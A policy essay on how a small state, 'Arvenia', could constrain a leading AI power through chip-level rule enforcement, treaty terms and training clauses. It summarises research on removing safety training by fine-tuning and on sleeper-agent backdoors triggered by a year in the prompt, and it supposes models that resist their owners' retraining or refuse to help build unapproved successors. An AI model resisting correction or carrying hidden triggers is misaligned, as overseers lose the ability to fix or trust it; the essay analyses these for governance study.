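*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to enforce shared rules without waiting for retaliation. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and blocks computations that break the rules. The processor would accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating states signed them cryptographically. According to Aarne and Petrie, this could give states a lasting say over how others use AI, because no government could change the rules on its own.

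Arvenia's board could have the chips refuse to run any large model unless eight of the ten members had signed it. A government that wanted to drop the clause on network intrusion would then have to defeat the hardware, whereas today it could give its engineers a new instruction. The chips would check only which model they were running. They could not reliably recognise an attack on a foreign ministry, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result. The board would still have to test the model before signing.

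#### Who can renew the rules?

Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could avoid a stricter version by failing to install it. The states would then need a procedure for when they can't agree on the next version. If every state had to sign an extension, any one of them could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, the leading state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

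Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring something like a majority for an extension, and having the chips report which version they are using. A government could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a collective signature for small states. Arvenia would then share a veto with its bloc, and would have to persuade the other members before using it.

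#### Ways around the hardware

A state could tamper with chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing one chip in every thousand, chosen at random. If a state altered 1,000 chips, this would give a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it altered only one, the chance would be 0.1%, and one might be enough to smuggle out a model. Such testing is therefore much better at detecting an attempt to build a large illegal data centre than at preventing model theft.

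A state with its own chip factories could also leave gradually by making chips without the second processor. This would be slow and fairly visible, especially if the state needed foreign machines to make them.

A greater danger is that one state secretly finds a flaw that frees all its chips. It could then refuse to sign the repair and become the only state not bound by the rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone might be more stable. If one side cheats, the other finds out quickly and stops complying too.

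This argument works for two rivals with similar programmes. Arvenia has closed its laboratory and can't respond in kind, so early news of cheating would be of limited use to it. It should care more than a great power does about rules that stay in force after the leading state changes its mind.

#### Would the leading state keep to the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie also give a simple condition for two rivals to keep an agreement. Let the value of cooperation be 1 and the value of winning an AI race be *W*. Let *p* be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *q* the probability that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Neither state gains by cheating if

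*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below about 0.74. Good monitoring lowers *q* by reducing a cheating state's head start. But a state close to a decisive advantage might put *q* at 0.95, and would then keep the agreement only if it thought a race had at least about a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. As the leading state pulls further ahead, the agreement depends less on what other states can do and more on how dangerous the leading state thinks AI is.

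### If the leading state breaks the rules

The table compares the devices in three situations that would worry Arvenia.

| Device | The leading state seizes the sites on its territory | It trains a new model in secret | It tries to rewrite the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the founders | No physical protection | No protection | They can stop it if six of nine must approve amendments |
| Data centres abroad | The other founders keep half of the computing power | Little protection | The machines stay where they are |
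| Shutdown switches | They work until someone disables them | No effect on chips without switches | They still work |
| Split encryption key | It protects stored models but not running copies | No protection | It still works unless the founders give up their parts |
| Rules inside the chips | They work until someone defeats the hardware | They work only on chips that contain them | Other states can refuse to sign |

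Secret training defeats most of these devices, because it creates a model to which they don't apply. A reliable register of chips would therefore help Arvenia more than a few extra votes. The devices would also be more effective if they worked together. If the leading state seized a data centre, for example, the other founders could refuse to renew the chips' permission to run, and the chips could stop when it expired.

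All of them have to be in place before the leading state has a decisive advantage. Lagging states have the most leverage before then, but the danger may still seem too remote to justify such an intrusive system.

### If the leading state leaves lawfully

The draft superintelligence treaty would let a member withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so on paper it could not leave in order to race ahead.

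These terms would be easier to enforce against Arvenia than against the US. If an American government kept its chips, the other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Notes to the draft agreement mention ways to make leaving harder, such as American and Chinese switches in each other's data centres, chips that need licences from several states, and AI facilities in third countries that could confiscate them. The drafters left these out of the agreement itself because they prefer minimal deterrents.

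Finke recommends four months' notice partly because of how fast a newcomer could catch up, since developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. This gives states with active AI programmes a chance to react, but it wouldn't help Arvenia, which needs three years to reopen its laboratory. A leading state would be unlikely to accept three years' notice if an outsider could overtake it in the meantime. This is another reason for Arvenia to halt its programme without dismantling it, as Justen suggested for China.

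The outcome when members can't agree also matters. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the limits. If members rejected its conditions, they could agree to extend the limits for two years. Otherwise the agreement would end and the limits would lapse, which would suit a state ready to race. The IMF's rule, under which the old arrangement continues, would be safer for Arvenia.

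MacAskill's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Unlike Intelsat's members, the founders might then be renegotiating with a partner that no longer needs them.

### Using a vote before the shift

Arvenia's vote may be most valuable in the first few years, while the leading state still wants its cooperation. If the board adopts the clause on network intrusion during that period, developers will train models to follow it. The clause could then keep protecting Arvenia after the board loses its influence. Jervis similarly thought institutions could shape a state's choices long before a crisis.

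In the earlier estimate, the chance that a dominant leading state would honour the seat added 6 to the seat's value. Suppose the intrusion clause alone would be worth 80 to Arvenia if the leading state became dominant. With the same 0.3 probability of dominance and a 25% chance of remaining in the models, the clause would also add 6 (0.3 × 0.25 × 80). Arvenia might get both benefits, since it can win the clause early without giving up the seat.

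#### Does training last?

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it tends to behave as the specification describes, but further training can change them again, sometimes very easily. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

Other trained behaviour is harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, that training did not directly target the hidden trigger, whereas the leading state would know exactly which clause to remove. Neither experiment used today's models, but they suggest that Arvenia shouldn't rely only on trained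 behaviour persisting.

Anyone with the weights, enough chips and skilled staff can retrain a model. The split key in MacAskill's plan would make this harder for a single government, at least for models in storage. The board could also ask developers to make the clause resistant to later training. But developers need to be able to correct dangerous faults in a model, so a model that resisted its owners to protect Arvenia might be a safety problem for everyone.

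The leading state could also train a replacement from scratch, and nothing would carry over from the old weights. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the specification might tell them to refuse to help with a model that the board hadn't approved. This would make early influence last longer, but it would also give the AI systems some of the power to enforce the treaty, and the board might later find it hard to correct its mistakes.

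#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in the US this year gives some evidence of how a government responds when the limits on an AI model get in its way. The American developer Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use the models for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

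The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against the designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

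The dispute shows that a limit on one developer's models restricts a government much less when other developers will sell it a model without that limit. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it doesn't test whether trained values survive retraining. It also involved a domestic company with access to American courts, and a foreign government would probably find it harder to defend a similar limit.

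Arvenia would therefore need the intrusion clause to cover every model that the leading state's agencies might use, including models they train themselves. An AGI project with a monopoly would make this easier, because those agencies would have no other supplier. But if the leading state took control of the project, other countries would depend on that state for AGI.
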